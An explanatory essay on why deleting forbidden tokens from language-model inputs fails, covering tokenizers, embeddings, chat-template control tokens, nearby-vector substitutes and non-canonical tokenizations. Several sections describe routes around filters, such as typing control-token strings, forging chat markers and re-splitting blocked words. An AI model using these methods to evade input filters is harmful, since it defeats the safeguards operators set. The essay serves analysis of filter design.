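# Why Stripping Forbidden Tokens Fails When Other Tokens Carry the Same Meaning

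## How text becomes the vectors a model reads

Sanitization means deleting, replacing or rewriting parts of an input before a language model reads it. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Companies sanitize inputs to keep out profanity, competitors' names, requests they do not want to serve, and the hidden markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The simplest filters work from a list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that blocks any prompt containing an exact match for a listed item. A customer can list up to 10,000 items of up to three words each. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* describes a filter that replaces listed words with a placeholder. By default, it ignores case and matches whole words only.

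Suppose a website's filter deletes the forbidden word "recipe", and a visitor types "Give me a recipe for apple pie, with quantities and oven temperature." The model receives "Give me a for apple pie, with quantities and oven temperature," and will almost certainly answer with a recipe, because the remaining words still make the request clear.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested much heavier deletion. It took 50 exercises from LeetCode, a public collection of programming problems, deleted the wording a tenth at a time, and ran the models' code against the original tests. With 90% of the prompt gone, the models still passed in about 85% of cases. However, the paper also describes each step as removing a tenth of the *remaining* words, which would leave about a third of them after ten steps, so the deletion may have been milder than it sounds. Every deletion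 also left in place the descriptive name of the function to write, and masking that name as well lowered the median pass rate to 65%. Because the exercises are public, the models may have recognised them and reproduced familiar solutions. That would fit another of the paper's results: when a single swapped word reversed the task, such as from maximum to minimum, only 54% of answers changed accordingly. Whether the models worked out the task from the remaining words or recognised the exercise, deleting most of the wording usually did not stop them from completing it.

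### From characters to vectors

The model never receives letters. Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, shows what it receives instead by running the sentence "The dog eats the apples" through the first stages of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

The sentence starts as characters. Unicode, the international standard for text, gives each character a number. Capital T is 84, h is 104, and e is 101. Letters that look the same can have different numbers, so the Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is 1072. The UTF-8 encoding stores each number as one or more bytes, which are values from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte, and a Japanese character usually takes three.

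A separate program, the tokenizer, then groups the bytes into tokens, the units the model processes. A token is often a word or part of one. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted for language. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol, and repeats. It does not merge across word boundaries. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

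GPT-2's vocabulary starts with the 256 byte values, numbered 0 to 255, and each merge adds a token with the next number. The first merge joins a space and "t" (256), and the third joins "h" and "e" (258). The seventh joins those two results into " the", with its leading space (262). After 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

The number that stands for a token is its token identifier. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them until none applies. The standard name for the result, used in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), is the canonical tokenization. It is the one sequence that a tokenizer normally produces for a given text, though other sequences can spell the same text. For Willison's sentence it is 464, 3290, 25365, 262, 22514. A reader takes "The" at the start (464) and " the" in the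 middle (262) for the same word, but the numbers don't show that they are related.

The numbers are also specific to each tokenizer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 encodes the same five words as 785, 5562, 49677, 279 and 40676. Vendors also change tokenizers between versions. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “tokenization”*, found that one long prompt grew from 5,039 tokens to 7,335 when Anthropic changed the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who keeps a list of forbidden identifiers has to rebuild it after such a change.

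The model next looks up each token's identifier in a table with one row per identifier. Each row is the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) adjusted during training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and embeddings of 2,880 numbers each, so the table holds about 579 million numbers. A second table of the same size at the model's output brings the total to the 1.16 billion "embed + unembed" parameters on the card. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so a given identifier retrieves the same row in every sentence.

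The model's layers add context to the vectors. The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers and the larger has 36. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and at earlier ones. After a few layers, the vector at "apples" contains some information about the dog and the eating. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal states.

At the end, the unembedding turns the last position's state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) writes the step compactly:

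$$p(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L(x)))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_L(x)$ is the state at the last position after the final layer, "norm" rescales it, and $W_u$ is the output table. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the process again.

The steps after the lookup cannot use the characters or the identifiers. If two inputs produce nearly the same vectors, later steps work on nearly the same numbers, though the layers can amplify a small difference.

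### Control tokens and chat templates

A model reads a conversation as one flat sequence of tokens, so developers mark structure such as speakers and turns with control tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common ones, which mark the start and end of a sequence, the start of a user's turn and the start of the assistant's turn, or pad short inputs to a uniform length. Developers add each control token as a fixed string with its own identifier instead of producing it through byte-pair merges. *LLMON* (2026) explains that the tokenizer neither splits this string nor joins it to adjacent text.

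A chat template is the fixed pattern of control tokens into which software places messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used model library, shows two models built on Mistral-7B whose templates use entirely different markers. It warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Some templates also encode which instructions take priority. The gpt-oss format labels each message with a role, and OpenAI trained the models to resolve conflicts between instructions in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

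Control tokens strongly affect the model's behaviour, and in many systems anyone can type one. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) explains that the tokenizer checks a table of added tokens before it processes ordinary text. The template needs this table to write control tokens, but the same function usually encodes users' messages too, so a control token's string inside a message also produces the reserved identifier. The paper's audit of the chat tokenizers of 256 popular open models found this behaviour in all of them.

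Whoever runs the tokenizer can choose whether a special token's string reaches the model as a special token or as ordinary text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-character marker in the Qwen3 models that can be encoded as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to identical text, so a log of the conversation looks the same either way. OpenAI's tokenizer library, in the copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork, stops with an error by default when a text contains such a string because, according to a comment in the code, special tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour. A wrapper in the documentation of PyTorch, another software library, turns that error off and encodes the string as ordinary text. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) reports that the AI researcher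 Andrej Karpathy compares the careless default of encoding these strings as special tokens to SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command.

### Where a filter can act

The pipeline offers four points at which a filter can step in. For the last word of the example sentence they look like this:

| Position | What the filter has to work with | What it can compare |
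|---|---|---|
| Characters | the string "apples" | equality with a listed string or pattern |
| Token identifiers | the number 22514 | equality with a listed number or sequence |
| Embeddings | the vector in that row of the table | distance to the vectors of listed tokens |
| Internal states | the vector at that position after some layer | distance to known states, or a trained classifier's score |

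The AWS and TrueFoundry products filter characters. Character filters take little compute, work with any model, and use a list that their owner can read. A filter on token identifiers can also distinguish a real control token from ordinary tokens that spell out the same characters, even though the string is identical in both cases. Tang and colleagues' system works on identifiers too, but for repair rather than protection. It looks up identifiers that a model handles badly and replaces them with other tokens that have the same text.

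For typed text, a token's vector adds no information to its identifier, because the identifier alone determines which row of the embedding table is used. But vectors, unlike identifiers, can be close without being equal, so a filter could catch an unlisted token whose vector is near that of a listed one. Whoever builds the filter must then choose a distance measure and a threshold, and show that tokens with nearby vectors have similar meanings.

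Internal states are the first place where a filter can use context. The word "shoot" has the same embedding in a request about photography as in a threat, but its internal states differ a few layers later. However, part of the model has to run before the filter can be applied. There is also no list of forbidden states to match exactly, so the filter has to be a classifier trained on examples, and it will flag some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones.

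### Three kinds of sameness

A filter works only if what it compares corresponds to what its owner wants to stop. Two inputs can be the same in three ways. They are the *same string* if their characters are identical. They have the *same token identifiers* if the tokenizer converts them to identical sequences of numbers. They have the *same effect* if the model responds to both in nearly the same way, by a stated measure such as its output probabilities or its success at a task.

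Token sequences with equal identifiers decode to equal strings. In one model under one setup, they also have the same effect, apart from small rounding differences. Zhan and colleagues note that repeated runs can diverge slightly even with random choice switched off, because the server groups requests differently. Equal strings don't guarantee equal identifiers or equal effects. The Qwen3 marker, for example, is one string with two possible identifier sequences, which need not have the same effect. A paraphrase often has the same effect as the original despite having a different string and different identifiers, so equal effects don't guarantee that either of those matches. A word list tests only the string, although the owner of a filter usually cares about the effect.

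The definition of effect needs the word "nearly" because two different token sequences almost surely lead to different internal states at the last position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this by treating the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters. That function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. Finding one parameter setting where the two states differ rules out the first case, so a randomly initialised model almost surely gives the two inputs different states. The paper also shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not move a model into the set where the states coincide.

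They also searched for counterexamples among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same state in any of the models they tested. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the internal states to 8 bits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to output probabilities, but notes that the proof assumes real numbers, while real models compute with finite precision. An exception is easy to construct by hand by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing.

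This result limits the claim that a model does not read names, because the model's internal states preserve the identity of every token. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 100 test prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small without an error. A model can therefore respond differently to two synonyms, or to two spellings of one word. Whether it does depends on its training, and we can find out only by measuring its behaviour.

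### Who can supply what

Someone who types into a chat window supplies only characters. The provider's server applies the template, runs the tokenizer and looks up the vectors. An attacker who plants text in a web page or document that the model later retrieves also supplies only characters. Both can produce only the vectors that some text maps to, so a discovery about an arbitrary vector threatens a text interface only if some text leads to the same behaviour. A few services accept token identifiers directly. Yang and colleagues point out that no defence inside the tokenizer applies to those callers, since they bypass it.

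Someone who has the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, can supply input at any stage. Zhan and colleagues did this for research when they replaced the vector of a control token with the average of the vectors for its ordinary spelling, an input that typed text cannot produce. The proof that different inputs give different states does not apply here, because it covers only sequences of tokens, not freely chosen vectors. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model or run it without the provider's filter. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

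## When nearby vectors mean the same thing, and when they do not

Deleting a token would achieve nothing if an allowed token had an identical vector. Real tokens have different vectors, but some of those vectors lie close together. That suggests a broader argument against filters that delete forbidden tokens:

1. The model acts on vectors.
2. A small change in a vector changes the model's behaviour only a little.
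3. A forbidden token has allowed neighbours, meaning tokens whose vectors lie close to its own.
4. Someone who wants the forbidden token's effect can find such a neighbour.
5. Therefore, deleting the forbidden token leaves its effect available.

The first premise holds for every step after the lookup. The next three are claims about particular models and tokens, and they can be false. They must also hold at compatible distances. If behaviour is stable only within a distance of 0.1, that stability doesn't extend to a neighbour at a distance of 1.

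Soft prompts are vectors that researchers feed directly to a model. They show how much vectors can do without matching any token. With glitch tokens, which models mishandle often because they rarely appeared in training, the exact token matters. Look-alike characters and alternative tokenizations show what substitutes are available to someone who can only type. Experiments that hide a word from a model's training labels test whether the remaining neighbours carry its effect, and forged chat markers test whether the argument also holds for control tokens.

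### Two ways to measure closeness

Researchers mostly use two measures of closeness. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and $|a|$ is the length of $a$. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance, $|a-b|$, is the straight-line distance between two points, so it also depends on the vectors' lengths.

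The two measures can disagree. Suppose a forbidden token has the vector f = (1.0, 0.2), and two allowed tokens have the vectors n = (0.9, 0.3) and m = (5.0, 1.0).

| Allowed token | Cosine similarity to f | Euclidean distance from f |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| m | 1.00 | 4.08 |

The vector m is five times f, so it points in the same direction as f but lies far from it. A filter that blocks the forbidden token and its closest neighbour would block m if it measures closeness by cosine similarity, and n if it uses Euclidean distance.

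*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a vector's length alone can also change which token is nearest by distance. If m shrinks toward zero without changing direction, f becomes its nearest token once m has lost 40% of its length. Neither distance nor cosine similarity is right for every purpose. Many models rescale a vector before each layer processes it, which favours cosine similarity, but they then add the layer's output to the unscaled vector, so length still has some influence.

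### How much a small change can do

The claim that small changes have small effects has a standard mathematical form:

$$|g(a)-g(b)| \le L\,|a-b|$$

Here $g$ measures some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as the probability that it answers a request. The number $L$, called a Lipschitz bound, limits how fast $g$ can change as the input moves. The vectors f and n are 0.14 apart. If $L$ is 0.5, swapping one for the other changes the probability by at most 0.07. If $L$ is 10, the limit is 1.4, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1.

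For real language models, the known bounds are far larger than 10. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports training transformers, the design behind most current language models, with a limit on $L$. With $L$ below 10, a model of 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. A bound that size guarantees an output change of less than 1 only for inputs less than $10^{-264}$ apart. The common 32-bit number format can't represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any two different vectors in that format.

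A bound describes the worst case, so a huge one doesn't show that a model is unstable. Newhouse and colleagues calculate a model's bound by adding and multiplying the bounds of its parts. Twenty consecutive steps with a bound of 10 each give $10^{20}$, even if no input triggers the worst case at every step. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in their model with a bound of $10^{264}$ was only 160, while the ordinary model reached 148,480.

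Part of the difficulty comes from attention, the step in which each position draws on information from other positions. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no finite $L$ covers all possible inputs to the standard form of attention. A finite bound exists within a limited region, but it grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured the largest possible effect of a small change and found that it grew roughly with the fourth root of the text's length on real text, and with the square root on text built to be difficult. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would therefore multiply the effect by about 3 on real text and by 10 on the difficult text.

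Since the theory guarantees so little, the premise depends on measurements. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the internal states that two prompts produce after the first layer, moved from one to the other in small steps, and ran the rest of the model at each step. One pair of prompts described a house at the end of a street and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". The output barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then barely changed again.

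Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Inside one, small changes have small effects, but at its edge a small step can change the model's prediction. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models with up to 7 billion parameters, the jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

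Two changes of equal size to a model's internal state can have very different effects on its output, depending on their direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated internal states in six models toward chosen directions without changing the states' length. They derived some directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The models' sensitivity, measured by the effect on output probabilities, differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance therefore can't show which of two equal-sized changes will have the larger effect.

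They also tested mixtures of two meaningful directions. A mixture had to be somewhat larger than a change in one direction to have the same effect, while mixtures of random directions showed no such difference. They interpret this as a sign that models suppress small changes that match no meaningful feature. Their fitted formula implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than a change in one of them.

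### How close the neighbours are

Every token has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour may be far away. For each of eight models, Jia and colleagues compared the input vectors of 4,096 randomly chosen tokens with those of the rest of the vocabulary. In every model, about 95% or more of the pairs were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows three of the models. Its last column converts the median cosine into a distance, with all vectors scaled to length 1.

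| Model | Median cosine to nearest neighbour | Cosine that 10% of tokens exceed | Median as a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.71 | 1.02 |

Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so a typical token in Qwen3-8B is only slightly closer to its nearest neighbour than to an unrelated token. In all three models, swapping a typical token for its nearest neighbour changes the vector by more than its own length, so the premise about small changes does not apply. If the model still behaves the same after the swap, it is because its later layers have learned to treat the two tokens alike.

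This weakens the argument as it applies to ordinary words, but the survey left out special tokens, so it doesn't show how close control tokens are to their neighbours.

You also can't carry a cosine threshold over from one model to another. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared dozens of open models and found two groups. In one, cosine similarities between tokens cluster tightly around zero, while in the other their average is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. A cosine of 0.3 would be exceptional in the first group but could be below average in the second. Nearly all models in the second group use the same embedding table for input and output, although this doesn't fully explain the split.

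The closest neighbours are often variants of the same word. Guha found that many of the most similar vectors belong to groups such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", while related words such as "cat" and "dog" are less similar. These variants are easy substitutes, but a filter can also find them without vectors. If its list contained only "cat", TrueFoundry's filter with default settings would catch "Cat" but miss "cats", and its owner could add the plural to the list.

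Some of a token's neighbours mean nearly the same thing, while others only share its topic. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of both from GPT-2-medium. The neighbours of "police" include "cops" and "Officers", which could often replace it. The neighbours of "Nissan" include "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota". If a Toyota dealer blocked "Nissan" and its neighbours to keep its chatbot from naming a competitor, it could also block its own brand. Some word fragments, such as "oit", have neighbours with no visible connection to them, including "mathemat" and "yip".

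An input table doesn't need to group tokens by meaning. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, drew each token as an image, turned the images into vectors and kept those vectors fixed during training. Nearby vectors in such a table belong to tokens that look alike. Models of up to 500 million parameters still learned to produce coherent text. Bochkov compared the learning curve of one of them with that of a conventional model, and the two learned about equally fast. He also reports that the model with fixed vectors scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by 22.3 to 11.4, but guessing would score about 25, so the difference is little evidence of better reasoning. The experiment shows that later layers can learn which tokens have similar meanings even if the input vectors don't contain that information.

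### Opposites as neighbours

Closeness is especially misleading for antonyms. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) gives examples from GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur together in text. The nearest neighbour of "east" was "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Antonyms end up close together because they occur in nearly the same contexts. For example, people describe restaurants, cars and holidays as expensive or inexpensive.

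Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties. With $d = 1-\cos(a,b)$ as the distance between two words, the sum is:

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\,1-d)\;+\sum_{\text{synonyms}} d\;+\;\text{penalty for separating old neighbours}$$

The first term pushes antonyms apart until they are perpendicular, and the second pulls synonyms together. The third preserves what the original vectors captured about other words. The method used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from dictionaries and similar resources. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgments rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

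Mrkšić and colleagues also used neighbourhoods much as a filter would. Their system had to recognise what a person wanted from a restaurant, and it treated every word within a chosen radius of a listed value, such as "expensive", as another way of saying it. The system scored 68.6 with exact matching, 72.5 with neighbourhoods from the original GloVe vectors and 73.4 after counter-fitting. Even neighbourhoods that contained antonyms were more useful than exact matching, but a mistaken match may do less harm in a restaurant guide than in a filter that blocks messages.

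Language models have the same problem. Lee and colleagues list "West" among the neighbours of "East" in GPT-2-medium. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) explains that antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" share a topic, temperature, but lie at opposite ends of its scale. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) examined vectors that already include context and found that replacing a word with its antonym, or negating the sentence, shifted them less than expected in every model tested.

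Yet models can distinguish antonyms from synonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared word pairs in the input table, a middle layer and the final layer. Cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether a pair was synonymous or opposite, but probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, could tell the two apart.

Suppose "hot" has the vector (1.0, 0.1) and "cold" has (1.0, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, and they are only 0.2 apart. If a later step multiplies the second coordinate by 50, it becomes 5 for "hot" and −5 for "cold". A neighbourhood filter for "hot" would block "cold", although the model would respond to the two words very differently.

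### Irregular neighbourhoods

A filter with one fixed radius also assumes that the radius means much the same thing around every token. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the related assumption that the vectors in an input table lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that can have any number of dimensions.

The test counts the tokens within a given distance of a chosen token and measures how the count grows as the distance increases. If points are spread evenly, doubling the distance takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. On logarithmic scales, both relationships are straight lines whose slopes equal the number of dimensions, 2 and 3. Around a point on a smooth manifold, the slope should stay constant over small distances. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the tokens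 lie on a smooth manifold when the slope changes by more than chance would explain, using a significance level of 0.001.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure called a fiber bundle, in which the slope can fall but not rise as the radius grows. A long, thin strip, for example, looks two-dimensional up close and like a line from farther away.

They applied the tests to four models. The test rejected a smooth manifold around 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma-7B's 32,016, 40 of Mistral-7B's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia-6.9B's 50,254. These tokens make up about 0.1% of each vocabulary, but passing the test doesn't show that a token's neighbourhood is smooth. The looser structure was rejected around 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral-7B, one in Llemma-7B and none in Pythia-6.9B.

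The counts need some caution. A test at the 0.001 level, run on 50,000 tokens without correction, would produce about 50 rejections by chance. Robinson and colleagues state that their reported p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest are between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the most extreme cases. The test also depends on a limit on how sharply the surface may curve, which they estimated by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

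The estimated number of dimensions varies much more widely. At small distances in GPT-2, a quarter of tokens had estimates of 20 or less, and another quarter had 531 or more. A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. An earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), found a similar contrast in GPT-2, where tokens containing digits had a median dimension of about 16, compared with about 500 for other tokens.

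A filter with a fixed radius could block a few sensible variants of one word but a large part of the vocabulary for another. In Mistral-7B, a quarter of tokens had an estimated dimension of 9 or less at small distances, and the median was 48. If the number of tokens within the radius grows as the test assumes, a 10% larger radius includes 2.4 times as many tokens at dimension 9 and about 97 times as many at dimension 48.

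Robinson and colleagues go further, arguing that if two prompts mean the same thing and only one contains an irregular token, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. They base this on a theorem that the irregular structure survives into the output for almost all transformers that meet certain conditions. With the small-distance estimate for Mistral-7B, the conditions hold once the output has at least 97 tokens. But the theorem shows only that the structure keeps its shape, not its size, so it doesn't establish how much the output changes. Robinson and colleagues also did not measure whether the models gave less stable answers.

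They suggest that words with several meanings cause some irregularities. The list for GPT-2 includes "affect" and "wins", which can each be a noun or a verb, but also "Malaysian" and "nuance", which are less obviously ambiguous.

### Closeness inside the model

Later layers compute many of the relations between meanings, so a filter might compare internal states instead of input vectors. Its designers would still have to choose which measure of similarity to use.

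Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, tested this with 1,200 sentences in five languages. Some were direct translations of each other. Others expressed the same idea in different words, such as "the object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature". The rest covered related or unrelated ideas. He averaged the models' internal states for each sentence and compared the averages at every layer of four models, each with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters.

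Cosine similarity didn't cleanly separate the groups at first, because the states differed mainly by language. Only two layers, both in Gemma 4 E4B, ranked every same-idea group above the related-idea groups, and those above the unrelated-idea groups. After Godoy Ortiz removed the few directions in which the states varied most, this order appeared in 76% of layers in Qwen 2.5 3B and 59% in Llama 3.2 3B, but only in about 20% in the other two models.

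The adjustment also raised the success rate of searches for the matching sentence among 40 candidates in another language, from 22.5% to 60.8% halfway through Llama 3.2 3B. Random guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time.

A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, gave a different order. It divides each difference by how much the states usually vary in that direction, so an unusual difference counts for more. Direct translations were closest under this measure, but different wordings of the same idea were the farthest apart, even farther than sentences on unrelated topics. A filter that used it to recognise forbidden requests would work well on literal translations but poorly on free paraphrases. Builders of filters on internal states therefore need to test the measure on the kinds of rewording it is meant to catch.

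### From a neighbour to a working substitute

People can usually find a substitute for an ordinary word without technical knowledge. Someone whose request for a "recipe" fails can ask for "cooking instructions" without knowing whether the vectors are close. For a token with no everyday synonym, such as a control token, they could look for candidates among tokens with nearby vectors. Anyone can read the input table of an open model, and computing power is not much of an obstacle. Robinson and colleagues' full analysis took about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor without a graphics card, almost all of it spent measuring the distance between every pair of tokens.

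The input tables of closed models are secret, and results from one model don't always carry over to another. Lee and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family and found that pairs of tokens that were similar in one model were usually similar in the others. But the larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output tables, and only their output tables matched well.

A token with a vector close to a stripped token's can replace it only if it also has a similar effect on the model. Closeness is a poor guide to this in soft prompts, where a vector can make a model perform one task while its nearest tokens describe something unrelated. This is called prompt waywardness. But researchers reported in 2025 that ordinary tokens with vectors near a removed control token's can reproduce much of its effect.

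To show that closeness causes such an effect, an experiment would have to compare nearby tokens with distant ones that are similar in other ways, such as spelling or position in the prompt. If the distant tokens worked equally well, a filter that blocked the original token and its neighbours would still fail, because the distant tokens could produce the same effect.

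## One text, many token sequences

Other tokens can usually spell the same text as a blocked token, so someone who wants its effect may not need a neighbour. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *Adversarial Tokenization* that Llama 3's tokenizer splits "tokenization" into token+ization, but its vocabulary also contains the pieces for token+iza+tion, which decodes to the same text.

These alternatives exist because byte-pair encoding builds longer tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. The tokenizer returns only the canonical sequence, but the model can process any sequence of tokens from that vocabulary.

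Twelve letters have 11 gaps between them, and a split can either cut or not cut at each gap, so there are at most $2^{11}$ = 2,048 splits. The actual number is usually lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy vocabulary with the 26 letters and the longer tokens "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The ten letters of "revolution" can be split in at most $2^9$ = 512 ways, but this vocabulary allows only nine. One is the whole word, and the other eight come from either keeping each of "re", "ol" and "ution" whole or breaking it into letters. Each extra letter doubles the upper limit, so nobody could list all the splits of a full sentence.

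### What a list of identifiers misses

Suppose a filter blocks the pair of identifiers for token+ization. The split token+iza+tion has a different sequence of identifiers, so it gets through. Covering every split could take 2,048 entries for this one word, plus more for versions with a capital letter or a leading space. A string filter needs only one entry, because every split decodes to the same letters. A filter that receives identifiers can do the same by decoding them to text before checking the list.

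The gap matters only if the model responds to both splits in nearly the same way. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, call this property tokenization invariance:

$$f(t_1) \approx f(t_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathrm{decode}(t_1) = \mathrm{decode}(t_2)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are token sequences, and $f$ is the model's output or internal state. A language model's design does not guarantee this property, and developers normally train models only on canonical sequences.

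### How well models handle unusual splits

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks without extra training. They kept the text of each question but changed its tokens. In one condition, they randomly chose a tokenization finer than the canonical one, and in the other, they split the text into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

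| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages make the weaker results look better than they are, because a model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. When its input was split into single characters, OLMo-2's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 77.0 to 32.4. That is 42% of its original score, but guessing among four options would earn about 25 points.

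Splitting the same text differently can also improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Results are worse in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its score on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. The same Llama model lost 12.3% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, although the two studies used different benchmarks. Models were more sensitive in languages whose text their tokenizers already break into many pieces.

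Training can make a model less sensitive to how text is split into tokens. Steger and colleagues found that random splits lowered the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. After they fine-tuned the model on varied splits, its accuracy stayed almost constant as they cut the test questions into more pieces, and it didn't get worse on text split the canonical way.

Zheng and colleagues trace the ability to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns from examples of instructions and responses. Before this stage, models that received single characters produced text such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". At best, 32% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words.

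Yet a pretrained Llama model could already recognise words in unusual splits. It repeated them correctly 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the chat version. Neither version could reliably distinguish an unusual split from a real misspelling. On a test where guessing would score 50%, the pretrained model scored 48.2% and the chat version 55.8%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model recognises the words but imitates the apparent misspellings, while the chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

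One experiment compared several ways of training a small pretrained model to find out which part of fine-tuning matters. Removing the template that separates the instruction from the response cut the share of common words in the model's output from 79% to 7%. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the usual chat template, so a clear boundary between the two texts seems to matter more than any particular marker.

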